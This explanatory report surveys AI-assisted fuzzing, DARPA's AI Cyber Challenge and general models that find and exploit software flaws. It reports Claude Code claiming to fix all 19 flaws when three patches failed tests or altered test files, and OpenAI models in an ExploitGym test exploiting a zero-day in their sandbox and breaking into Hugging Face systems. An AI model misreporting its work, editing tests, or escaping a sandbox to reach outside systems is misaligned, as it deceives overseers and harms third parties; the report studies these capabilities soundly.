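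Chance is one reason comparisons go wrong. In the re-test by Nicolae and colleagues, AFL reached an average of 1,837 jumps in a map-projection library, with a standard deviation of 1,621. With that much variation, a fuzzer could win by luck if a comparison used only a few runs, and the researchers recommend 30.

They also recommend comparing a new fuzzer with the best current one in its fastest configuration, and measuring every fuzzer's coverage with the same tool. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, since both EcoFuzz and the hierarchical scheduler looked much better against older fuzzers than against stronger ones.

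Nicolae and colleagues also recommend that researchers run ablations on the learned part of fuzzers that learn. Yue and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by adding EcoFuzz's adaptive budget to another AFL variant, which then found more paths in both programs they tried.

### Rewarding coverage when the goal is a flaw

The most direct reward would be 1 for an input that triggers a flaw and 0 for any other. *NEUZZ* explains that this is impractical because nearly every input scores 0, which gives the learner almost no guidance. Inputs that reach new code are much more common, and a fuzzer cannot trigger a flaw in code it never runs.

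Yue and colleagues also decided against rewarding crashes, because a learner could collect the reward repeatedly by triggering the same crash. Some learners are rewarded for both coverage and finding vulnerabilities. One is RLF, a fuzzer for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), which found more vulnerabilities than the leading tools, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming.

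A fuzzer can run out of new coverage long before its search is over. Wang, Song and Yin give the example of a small maze game in which each letter of the input moves the player one step. Five one-letter inputs cover every kind of move, including an invalid one. After that, a fuzzer that counts only new jumps in the code cannot distinguish a route towards the exit from one that goes nowhere. *HiFuzz* (2026), a reinforcement learner for testing processors, deals with scarce coverage rewards by adding a second reward for tests unlike earlier ones.

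Crash counts can also be misleading. On one program, AFLFast.new produced 76 distinct crashes and EcoFuzz 63, but only EcoFuzz found two previously unknown memory errors. None of the rewards described here measures whether an attacker could turn a crash into an exploit.

These learners are also limited because each one improves a single choice inside a loop designed by people, and better rewards would not change that. A bandit can learn that deleting bytes works better than shuffling them, but it can't invent a kind of change that isn't on its list. NEUZZ can pick out promising bytes, but it applies a fixed set of changes to them. Much of what these systems learn is also specific to one program. A network trained to predict the jumps in an image library has to be retrained for a PDF reader.

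### Language models that write the inputs

A language model can write a whole input, which gives the learner more freedom than choosing from a list of changes. This is especially useful for testing programs such as JavaScript engines, which run code from web pages. Random changes to code usually break its grammar, and the engine rejects the code before it can reach deeper flaws.

CovRL-Fuzz, a 2024 system for testing JavaScript engines, combines a language model with reinforcement learning. Its reward is higher for inputs that reach rarely covered code and includes a penalty for invalid ones, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* reports that the system found 58 security bugs, 50 of them previously unknown.

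Those are real flaws in real software, but a bug count alone doesn't show an advantage over a strong conventional fuzzer, which might have found the same bugs with the same computing budget. It also doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning added, since the language model could already write JavaScript. Measuring that would require testing the same model from before the reinforcement learning, in the same fuzzer and for the same amount of computing time.

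## The AI Cyber Challenge: fuzzers and language models combined

DARPA's second contest for automated hacking systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the first, in 2016, the systems worked on small compiled programs that the organisers had written for it. For the second, DARPA and the US health research agency ARPA-H chose real open-source projects in C and Java, gave the teams the source code, and supplied credits for commercial language models. All seven finalists combined these models with fuzzing, though in very different proportions, and their results give a rough estimate of how much the models added.

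### Real projects with planted flaws

Forty-two teams entered. The semifinal in August 2024 used five projects, among them the Linux kernel and the database SQLite3. DARPA (2024) reported that the teams' systems together found 22 planted flaws, patched 15, and found one real bug in SQLite3. Programme manager Andrew Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, puts the total number of planted flaws at 59. Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final.

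The final began on 26 June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, including curl and the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They modelled most of them on past flaws but wrote them by hand so that language models could not have memorised the answers during training.

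In 16 of the tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the project, and the systems had 12 hours to look. In the other 32, the systems received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find any flaws it introduced. Each project came with harnesses, which are small programs that feed an input to one part of the code, and a proof of vulnerability had to work through one of them. The harnesses followed the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

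Zhang and colleagues, who studied the final's full records and the finalists' code, explain that the organisers based points on how much work a submission would save a developer.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2, falling to 1 at the deadline |
| Patch | 6, falling to 3 |
| Verdict on a warning from a code-scanning tool | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| Bundle linking submissions about the same flaw | Up to 7, or as low as −7 if a link was wrong |

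The organisers then reduced a team's total for each task if many of its submissions were wrong. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues list fit the formula

multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of submissions that were correct. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one at 40% lost 13%.

A patch was worth three times as much as a proof, so the scoring rewarded fixing bugs more than finding them. The organisers also tested every patch against proofs from all the teams. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the seven systems published just before the results, describes the company's plan to submit proofs that might break its rivals' patches.

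### Two routes to a proof

The finalists looked for flaws in two ways. The first was conventional fuzzing assisted by a language model. All seven ran many fuzzers in parallel, and six had models write starting inputs for them. The models usually wrote a short Python program that produced the input, which is easier than writing a complicated file byte by byte. For the image library in the earlier example, a model could work out from the harness's code that it takes a picture as input, then write a program that builds valid pictures of several kinds.

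Four teams also used the model when the fuzzer stalled. The model read the source code around the check blocking progress and wrote an input to pass it. Driller had used symbolic execution for this. In 2025 only Atlantis, the winning system, still used symbolic methods alongside its fuzzers.

In the other route, language models produced the proof directly. Five teams had agents search the code for suspicious places, often with help from static analysers, which scan source code for risky patterns without running it. These searches produced far more candidates than anyone could test, so the systems had to filter them. RoboDuck, the security firm Theori's system, used the probability the model assigned to its own answer as a measure of confidence that took little compute.

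An agent then wrote an input for a promising candidate, ran it, studied the result and tried again. In some systems, it could also see which code the input had reached or step through the program in a debugger. Three teams each split this work between two agents. One worked on getting the program to reach the suspicious line, and the other looked for values that would trigger the flaw there.

Most of the teams that used both routes connected them. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how FuzzingBrain, from a team led by Texas A&M University, used a shared folder to keep a model's failed inputs for ten minutes as possible starting points for the fuzzer. Three teams also passed information from the fuzzer to the model. Coverage records showed the model which code was still unexplored, and the second agent could start from an input that had reached a suspicious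 line without triggering anything.

### How much four teams left to the model

BugBuster, from an academic team called 42-b3yond-6ug, relied least on language models. It searched for bugs with fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and used the models only for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. Based on interviews, Trail of Bits classed it as an even mixture of AI and traditional methods, but Zhang and colleagues, who read the code, place it firmly on the fuzzing side.

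Trail of Bits gave the models more to do in Buttercup, its expert-designed workflow built on mid-tier models, but used them only where ordinary tools worked badly. Even so, *ATLANTIS* reports that Buttercup sent the models 12.8 billion tokens (word fragments) of input, about three times as many as Atlantis did.

Of the four, Theori relied most on language models. It describes the usual approach as "fuzzing-first", with language models used mainly to patch the bugs that fuzzers find. In *Building Effective LLM Agents*, the company argues that this makes limited use of the models, though it concedes that the approach could support a competitive entry. Theori's own system, RoboDuck, also ran fuzzers, but its agents could get from a suspected flaw to a proof without them (Theori, 2025).

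Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built a system called Atlantis that ran several independent search systems and eight patching agents. The team considered any technique worth including if it found something the others missed. Some of the search modules used no language model, so that Atlantis could keep running if the model credits ran out or a provider's service failed.

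| System | Spent on language models | Spent on computing | Accepted proofs | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $29,400 | $73,900 | 43 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | $21,100 | $18,500 | 28 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | $11,500 | $20,300 | 34 | 210.7 |
| BugBuster | $1,100 | $38,700 | 41 | 105.0 |

The proof counts come from *ATLANTIS*. They appear to include real flaws as well as planted ones, because *ATLANTIS* lists 28 for FuzzingBrain, the same total that Sheng and colleagues say includes six real flaws.

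BugBuster had nearly as many accepted proofs as the winner and spent about 4% as much on language models. This supports the narrow tools, but the evidence is weaker because Buttercup and RoboDuck broke down partway through the final, and many of the flaws planted in the later tasks were easy for a fuzzer to find. Judging the models' contribution requires knowing which flaws a fuzzer could have found without them.

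### What plain fuzzing could find

Zhang and colleagues measured this after the contest by running ordinary parallel fuzzing, with no language model, on the harnesses that led to the planted flaws. Each harness ran on 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They counted a flaw as solvable if any of three runs found it. The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | C | Java | Total |
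|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Plain fuzzing found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the finalists found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Plain fuzzing found 75% of the flaws in C and 17% of those in Java. Java programs in the contest often expected highly structured input, such as valid XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers handle these badly because each attempt takes so long. The Java projects also came with poorer starting inputs.

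The figure for C is high partly because the organisers planted flaws that were easy to trigger in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks (a tool for getting round internet censorship). They wanted those tasks to test patching and the ability to tell similar flaws apart. Those three projects contained 21 of the 40 C flaws. The result therefore doesn't mean that a fuzzer would find three-quarters of the unknown flaws in real C software, much of which OSS-Fuzz has already fuzzed for years.

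The researchers' fuzzer also had an advantage over the contest systems because it ran only on harnesses that led to a flaw, while the finalists had to spread their effort over about 300. But with a longer run or better starting inputs, the fuzzer might have found more than 34 flaws.

### What the finalists added

Every finalist except Lacrosse, which crashed early, found between 7 and 16 flaws that basic fuzzing missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. Model-written inputs were by far the most common addition to basic fuzzing, and few teams improved their fuzzers in other ways. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus language models, yet all three found several flaws that fuzzing alone missed.

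The flaws support this explanation. Some could be reached only if the input matched a text pattern, or only after the program had decompressed the data or decoded a web address. A random change to compressed data usually ruins it, but a model that has read the code can write the necessary data and then compress it. Triggering other flaws required a valid PDF or spreadsheet with a particular feature, and the systems could work out the format from the source code.

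Fifteen of the 22 extra flaws were in change-based tasks. The changes in which the organisers had planted a flaw were 163 to 1,407 lines long, which a language model can read in full. Conventional security engineering has a technique for such tasks, directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that come closer to a chosen piece of code. Atlantis and BugBuster both used it, but every flaw they found in the change-based tasks was also found by at least one system without it. Directed fuzzing may still have saved time, which a count of unique finds would not measure.

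Only seven of the 22 were in tasks where the flaw could be anywhere. The contest is therefore better evidence of how well language models examine code they are directed to than of how well they choose where to look.

Neither approach worked on two curl flaws that sat behind several steps of encryption or scrambling, where a model's small mistakes added up. The other failures were in one PDFBox harness with six flaws that caused hangs or used up memory. Once the fuzzer found an easy hang, it kept triggering it and got no further into the program. A system could have patched the first flaw and continued, but none tried this.

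This is not a full ablation, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody reran a finalist's system with its language models switched off. Atlantis planned to give each project 1,500 to 3,000 cores, so some of its extra finds may have come from more fuzzing. Nobody tested language models without fuzzers either. The results are good evidence that a combined system finds flaws that plain fuzzing misses, but they do not show whether the models needed the fuzzers to find those flaws.

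The finalists' own records don't settle this. Some systems logged which component produced each proof, but the logs of two teams support opposite conclusions. Of the 118 Atlantis proofs that passed the organisers' automatic checks, *ATLANTIS* credits 49% to a module that simply ran the fuzzer supplied with each task, and another 8% to the supplied starting inputs. The two most productive language-model modules in the same part of the system together account for 13%. Sheng and colleagues report that in the three practice rounds before the final, FuzzingBrain's language models found nearly all of its proofs and its fuzzer found only one or two.

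Both tallies credit whichever component produced the final input. If a model writes a nearly correct file and the fuzzer changes the last byte, the fuzzer gets credit for the proof. The *ATLANTIS* report warns that its figures miss this kind of help. If a fuzzer and a model could each find a flaw alone, the faster one gets the credit. FuzzingBrain produced most of its proofs within half an hour and used a single basic fuzzer, while Atlantis ran fuzzers on a very large scale. The tallies mainly reflect where each team put its effort. Sheng's team later concluded that it had probably missed flaws by doing so little conventional fuzzing.

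### A general coding agent tries the patches

Finding flaws matters more for offence than repairing them, but the contest tasks on which researchers tried a general agent were patching tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, a working proof and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. They gave the same material to MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent that was one of the eight in Atlantis. Each agent had three runs per flaw, with up to three patches per run.

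Claude Code, a general programming agent, produced valid patches for 33 flaws at about $120 in model fees, and MultiRetrieval, a component of the winning system, did so for 31 at about $222. The general agent did at least as well as the component. The finalists together patched 43 flaws, including 16 that both agents failed to fix. The finalists failed to patch nine flaws that at least one of the two agents could fix, mostly because of problems in other parts of their systems.

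Many patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong. Expert reviewers rejected 20 of 53 such patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval (46%). For instance, an agent might stop an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions, without fixing the mistake that caused the loop. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

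The most accurate finalists did better than Claude Code. About 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Buttercup's were wrong, and all 11 from Artiphishell, the entry from the 2016 finalist Shellphish, were right. These systems had extra safeguards, such as testing a patch against several proofs of the same flaw or fuzzing the repaired program for a few minutes. But part of the difference may be because the finalists could choose when to submit a patch, while Claude Code had to attempt all 63 flaws. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain were far less accurate than Claude Code, with 68% and 77% of their patches wrong.

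A later experiment favoured the general agent more clearly. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, compared four designs on 19 Java flaws from the contest's change-based tasks. They could hold the model fixed, because all four designs ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Design | Flaws patched, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 16 |
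| Single patching agent | 13 |
| Fixed workflow from FuzzingBrain | 10 |
| Team of specialised patching agents | 8 |

With GPT-5, the specialised designs ranked differently. The team of agents patched 13 and the other two patched 12 each. Xu and colleagues suggest that tools built for patching made those systems rigid, whereas Claude Code could explore a project much as a developer would. This exploration used far more tokens.

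Their standard for success was lower than in the earlier test. A patch counted if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, and no expert reviewed it afterwards, so the number of sound repairs is probably smaller than reported for every design. Claude Code reported that it had fixed all 19 flaws, but in three cases the patched program either failed the tests or included altered test files. Anyone using such an agent has to check its work independently, and much of a finalist's system was there to do that checking.

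### Why the final scores do not rank skill

Atlantis won $4 million with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Buttercup's 219.4. Zhang and colleagues found that stability explains most of the spread in scores. The organisers released tasks in seven phases. Buttercup and RoboDuck kept pace early on, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth.

The most likely cause is a Wireshark task in the third phase. Wireshark compiled into 47 harness programs of about 21 gigabytes each, roughly a terabyte in total, and a system that managed its disks badly could crash. The researchers could not confirm this because the teams had uploaded only part of their logs. FuzzingBrain submitted nothing after the fourth day, and its makers never found out why because the logs disappeared with the rented machines that held them.

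Nearly every system had some fault of this kind. A bug in BugBuster's patch submission code left it with 14.2 patch points, against 171.0 for Atlantis, and accounts for much of BugBuster's sixth-place finish. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Atlantis, which won the competition, failed without warning on every task from POI, a Java library for office documents.

Systems also lost proofs they already had because of smaller mistakes. One systemd flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that checked each proof once discarded valid ones. Five flaws in shadowsocks were a few lines apart in the same function, and several systems treated them as one.

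Buttercup took second place ahead of RoboDuck because its submissions were more accurate. According to Trail of Bits, Theori's policy for RoboDuck allowed up to two speculative patches for every one backed by a proof. RoboDuck lost 16.3 points in penalties. Without penalties, it would have scored about 227 points and Buttercup 220. Trail of Bits (2025) had suspected that accuracy made the difference before the data came out. FuzzingBrain's accuracy was low because a missing parameter made its patch checker crash silently, so many patches were submitted untested.

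A high score shows that a system worked, and some partial scores are also informative. RoboDuck earned the most points for Java proofs, even though it broke down, and Atlantis and BugBuster earned the most for proofs in C. That fits the fuzzing results, since RoboDuck relied most on the models and plain fuzzing was weakest in Java. A low score is much harder to interpret, because it could come from weak techniques, a crash or a bad strategy.

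Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only plain fuzzing and simple patching agents would have reached the top three if it had run reliably throughout the competition. Most teams lacked reliability rather than sophisticated search. Attackers need this reliability less, because one useful flaw in one program may be enough, while a defender needs a system that works on every project it receives.

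### Counting the flaws and the money

Published totals for the final differ. At the awards in August 2025, Carney announced that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers later determined that there had been only 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) includes the correction, which raises the shares to 86% and 68%. The counts of 54 and 43 combine the results of all seven systems, and no single system came close to 54.

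The number of real flaws also grew, and every finalist found at least one. DARPA reported 18, 12 of them in Java, and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in 10 projects, with 12 patched. Neither source explains the difference, but the likely reason is further checking, since DARPA published its figure while it was still reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers and Zhang's team worked from the full database months later.

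These real flaws are the best sign that the systems can find more than the planted flaws, which the organisers had designed for automated systems to find. They are also the flaws for which there is the least evidence about what each component contributed, because the fuzzing comparison covered only planted ones.

The seven teams spent $359,000 during the final, including $82,000 on language models, according to Carney. Team Atlanta spent the most, at $103,300, and scored 3.8 points per thousand dollars. Theori had the highest rate, at 6.6. Spending on language models closely tracked the final ranking, but this doesn't show that the models accounted for the points, because a system that runs for longer also spends more.

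DARPA advertised an average cost of about $152 per task, and Carney's slides define a task as one successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle. Dividing the $359,000 total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. The tables in Zhang and colleagues contain only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, and Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, so DARPA's average probably includes duplicates. Without them, the cost is roughly $830 per success. The cost per distinct flaw, counting all 79 planted and real ones, is about $4,500, including patching.

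Even that leaves out the cost of building the systems. *ATLANTIS* reports that each finalist received $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in language-model credits for development. The teams worked for up to two years.

### Release and later use

Teams had to open-source their systems to collect their prizes. Four did so on the day of the awards, and the other three followed later. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version that runs on an ordinary laptop and within a budget suited to a single project.

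The released systems produce proofs of vulnerability and patches but no exploits, because exploits earned no points. An attacker would have to write those separately. Zhang and colleagues say one risk of publishing these designs is that someone could adapt them to generate exploits automatically.

More than six months after the code's release, Chin and colleagues found that the systems remained largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down. Only four of the seven teams had provided a way to run their systems locally, and none had built its system so that others could take out one component and try it elsewhere.

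OSS-CRS addresses this with a common platform that runs such systems on one machine, limits what each can spend, and lets them exchange inputs, proofs and patches. Its developers moved Atlantis's three search systems onto it, which took one to about four days of work for each. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects, some of which OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed heavily for years. Each run had 16 processor cores and was limited to 24 hours and $50 of language model use.

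Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When Chin and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fixed three of the 10 and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet responded about the other six. The results suggest that Atlantis can be useful without its contest budget. It is unclear how much the language models contributed, because the researchers published no matching run with a plain fuzzer. OSS-CRS makes that test possible, and its creators plan to compare techniques individually and in combination once they have added more of the finalists' systems.

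## General models that find and exploit software flaws

Teams of specialists spent up to two years building the systems that reached the final of DARPA's 2025 contest. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and had written working exploits for some of them. The model ran inside an ordinary coding tool with little added security engineering. Results like this are the main evidence that offensive skill can come from general ability. That evidence is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

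### How a general agent searches

A general agent examining the image library from the earlier example would start by reading the code that handles uploaded pictures. Once it suspected the memory mistake, it would create a picture to trigger it, run the library on that picture and read the output. If nothing broke, it could use a debugger to see how far the library got in processing the picture, revise its guess and try again. A fuzzer is guided mostly by which code each input reached, whereas an agent can use anything the computer prints, as well as programmers' comments in the code.

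*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple scaffold that Anthropic used. The researchers put the target program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access. They then started Claude Code inside it with a short request to find a vulnerability. The model worked alone until it either reported a flaw, with a proof and instructions for reproducing it, or concluded that there was none.

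The researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy read each report and filtered out flaws that were real but too minor to matter.

This scaffold contains far less expert knowledge than a contest entry such as Buttercup, and its users didn't need much either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by the next morning. But one narrow tool, the sanitizer, mattered a great deal. The team searched mostly for memory errors, partly because the model could confirm them with a sanitizer, which security engineers had built to detect such errors.

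The search still took many attempts. On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

### From beginner tasks to unknown flaws

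In 2024, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to the AI Security Institute. Cybench, a benchmark from that year, consists of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. By June 2026, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had come close to the maximum score on Cybench, leaving it of little use for testing the strongest models.

Models learned to find the planted flaws in capture-the-flag tasks before they could find flaws that occur in real software by accident, and they learned to find these accidental flaws before they learned to exploit them. Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search Firefox for bugs and reported 112 to Mozilla, all of which proved to be real. But Opus 4.6 almost never managed to write an exploit by itself.

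Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had survived years of fuzzing. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed so heavily that they have written whole papers on how to do it. The flaw appears only when a video frame has an enormous number of separate pieces, while an ordinary frame has a handful. Random changes to ordinary videos are very unlikely to produce such a frame, but someone reading the code can notice that the program stores each piece's number in a space too small for the largest values.

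### Anthropic's explanation

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them.

Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into a working exploit only twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of a processor register. The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox but lacked other defences and the browser's sandbox, which limits what a malicious web page can reach. So none of these exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

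The comparison shows how quickly the ability grew, but not what caused it. A later model adds evidence that the ability can grow without targeted training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, states that the company did not deliberately train that model on cybersecurity tasks either. In a standardised version of the Firefox test with 250 attempts, Opus 5 wrote 131 working exploits, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, wrote 22. If Anthropic's descriptions are right, large gains have happened without targeted training at least twice, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check.

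The words "explicitly" and "deliberately" are also consistent with a model learning a lot about security. The training data includes public web pages, some of which describe past attacks in detail. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it occasionally referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

Memory does not explain everything the model did. Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench, on an exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Public exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of one of them had discussed a more reliable plan but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, although nobody had published the technique for this exploit.

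### What four benchmarks require

Public benchmarks allow comparisons between models from different developers, but they start and end at different points on the path from flaw to attack.

| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of a known flaw | An input that crashes the program through that flaw |
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it | Up to 16 capabilities, ending with running the attacker's own code |
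| ExploitGym | The source code, a description of a known flaw and a proof of vulnerability | Running unauthorised code and using it to read a hidden string |
| FrontierCyber | A real, current product and a security goal | Reaching the goal by any route |

CyberGym, a benchmark from 2025, covers 1,507 past flaws in 188 large software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The model gets a description of each flaw and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. The best models now score so high that Anthropic has stopped using the benchmark. A perfect score is probably impossible, because Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

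ExploitBench and ExploitGym both specify which flaw the model should exploit, so neither measures whether it can find flaws. They check results differently. ExploitBench's grading program tests early steps by running the same input on the vulnerable and patched versions of V8. For later steps, it repeats the exploit with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails.

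ExploitGym covers more kinds of target, including the Linux kernel, but it relies on a language model to judge whether an exploit used the intended flaw. This check is necessary because Mythos Preview captured 226 hidden strings, 69 of them through other flaws. In Anthropic's July tests, each model judged its own exploits, which makes those scores less trustworthy.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models also used these skills outside the benchmark. According to Decipher, models taking the ExploitGym test without their usual safeguards exploited a zero-day in the software that gave them limited internet access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to solve the benchmark.

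The FrontierCyber benchmark comes closest to testing the whole job of an attacker. Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, made the benchmark, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to the goal. Some require a zero-day, and others require the model to exploit a known flaw in a realistic set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%), and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

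Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite, which fits Irregular's overall judgement that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The three lower labels are a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

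GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days during the test. It turned one, in a widely used open-source database, into an exploit that ran commands with the database server's privileges. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, as Anthropic had in its Firefox test.

In a separate set of small tasks, average success at vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, but success at evasion (avoiding detection) barely changed, from 51% to 52%. This is evidence against the simplest version of the general view, in which a better model is better at every part of hacking.

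### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, and scores on it have risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as this trend would predict for a model released seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

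Some early comparisons rated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal. According to Epoch AI, this was because some testers used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and because several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the models.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four harder tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, and SCONE-bench, in which models steal simulated money from smart contracts. Anthropic helped create SCONE-bench, and its staff also ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, according to Cheng and colleagues. ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts afterwards. The cyber range results are the most independent, because a government institute built the ranges and ran the tests itself.

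### General ability or skill with software

Anthropic lists code first among the causes, which affects what "general" means here. To repair a large program, a coding agent must read unfamiliar code, run it, work out why it fails and test a change. Finding a flaw involves nearly the same work. A model trained intensively on programming has therefore been trained in much of a hacker's job, even if none of its exercises were about security. In that case, the "general" skill behind these results is skill with software, which is broader than security engineering but narrower than general intelligence.

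Comparing successive models doesn't show how much of the gain in exploit ability comes from programming, because their other abilities improve at the same time. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at office work, mathematics and scientific reasoning as well as at coding and exploits. A clean test would need two models that differed only in how much they were trained on programming.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on many general tests and ahead on some. If exploitation depended only on general ability, the two models should write exploits about equally well.

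| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz test: targets crashed | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz test: targets fully hijacked | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox test: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: exploits that ran the attacker's code | 2 | 99 | 132 |

The OSS-Fuzz test is Anthropic's own. The model receives a fully patched open-source program and one of about 830 entry points, with no hint about any flaw. It has to find a flaw and then develop the exploit as far as it can. The 38.5% figure for Opus 4.8 may be a mistake, because Epoch AI gives 61.5% for the same model. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share of failures.

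Opus 5 crashed almost as many programs as Mythos 5 but hijacked far fewer. This may be because Mythos 5 learned something in training that helps with exploits in particular. If so, general capability alone would not explain the difference.

A small general advantage could also produce the gap, because an exploit requires many steps to go right. Suppose an exploit has ten steps and the model gets one chance at each. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its exploits, while one that succeeds 97% of the time will finish about 74%. Real agents can retry failed steps, which would change these figures, but small differences in per-step success would still add up over many steps.

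Partial scores on ExploitBench fit this second explanation. In the version with coaching, Opus 5 averaged 10.1 of the 16 capabilities and Mythos 5 averaged 10.8, about 7% more, but Mythos 5 completed a third more exploits. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average score rose from 5.6 to 10.1, while complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. Counting only complete exploits can therefore make steady progress look like the sudden arrival of a new skill, which may partly explain the jump from 2 to 181 on Firefox.

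Mythos is a general model, despite its reputation as a separate security model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, the version available to everyone, has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The same model therefore writes exploits for approved security teams and helps ordinary customers with programming and office work.

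### Discovery and the size of the search

Most of these results concern exploitation. In the Firefox comparison, the weaker model had found the flaws in advance, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym also supply the flaws. Carlini and colleagues present three discoveries in detail, but none led to a takeover. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines, and the researchers think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The third was in a program that keeps virtual machines separate from the computer they run on, and Mythos Preview failed to produce a working exploit for it.

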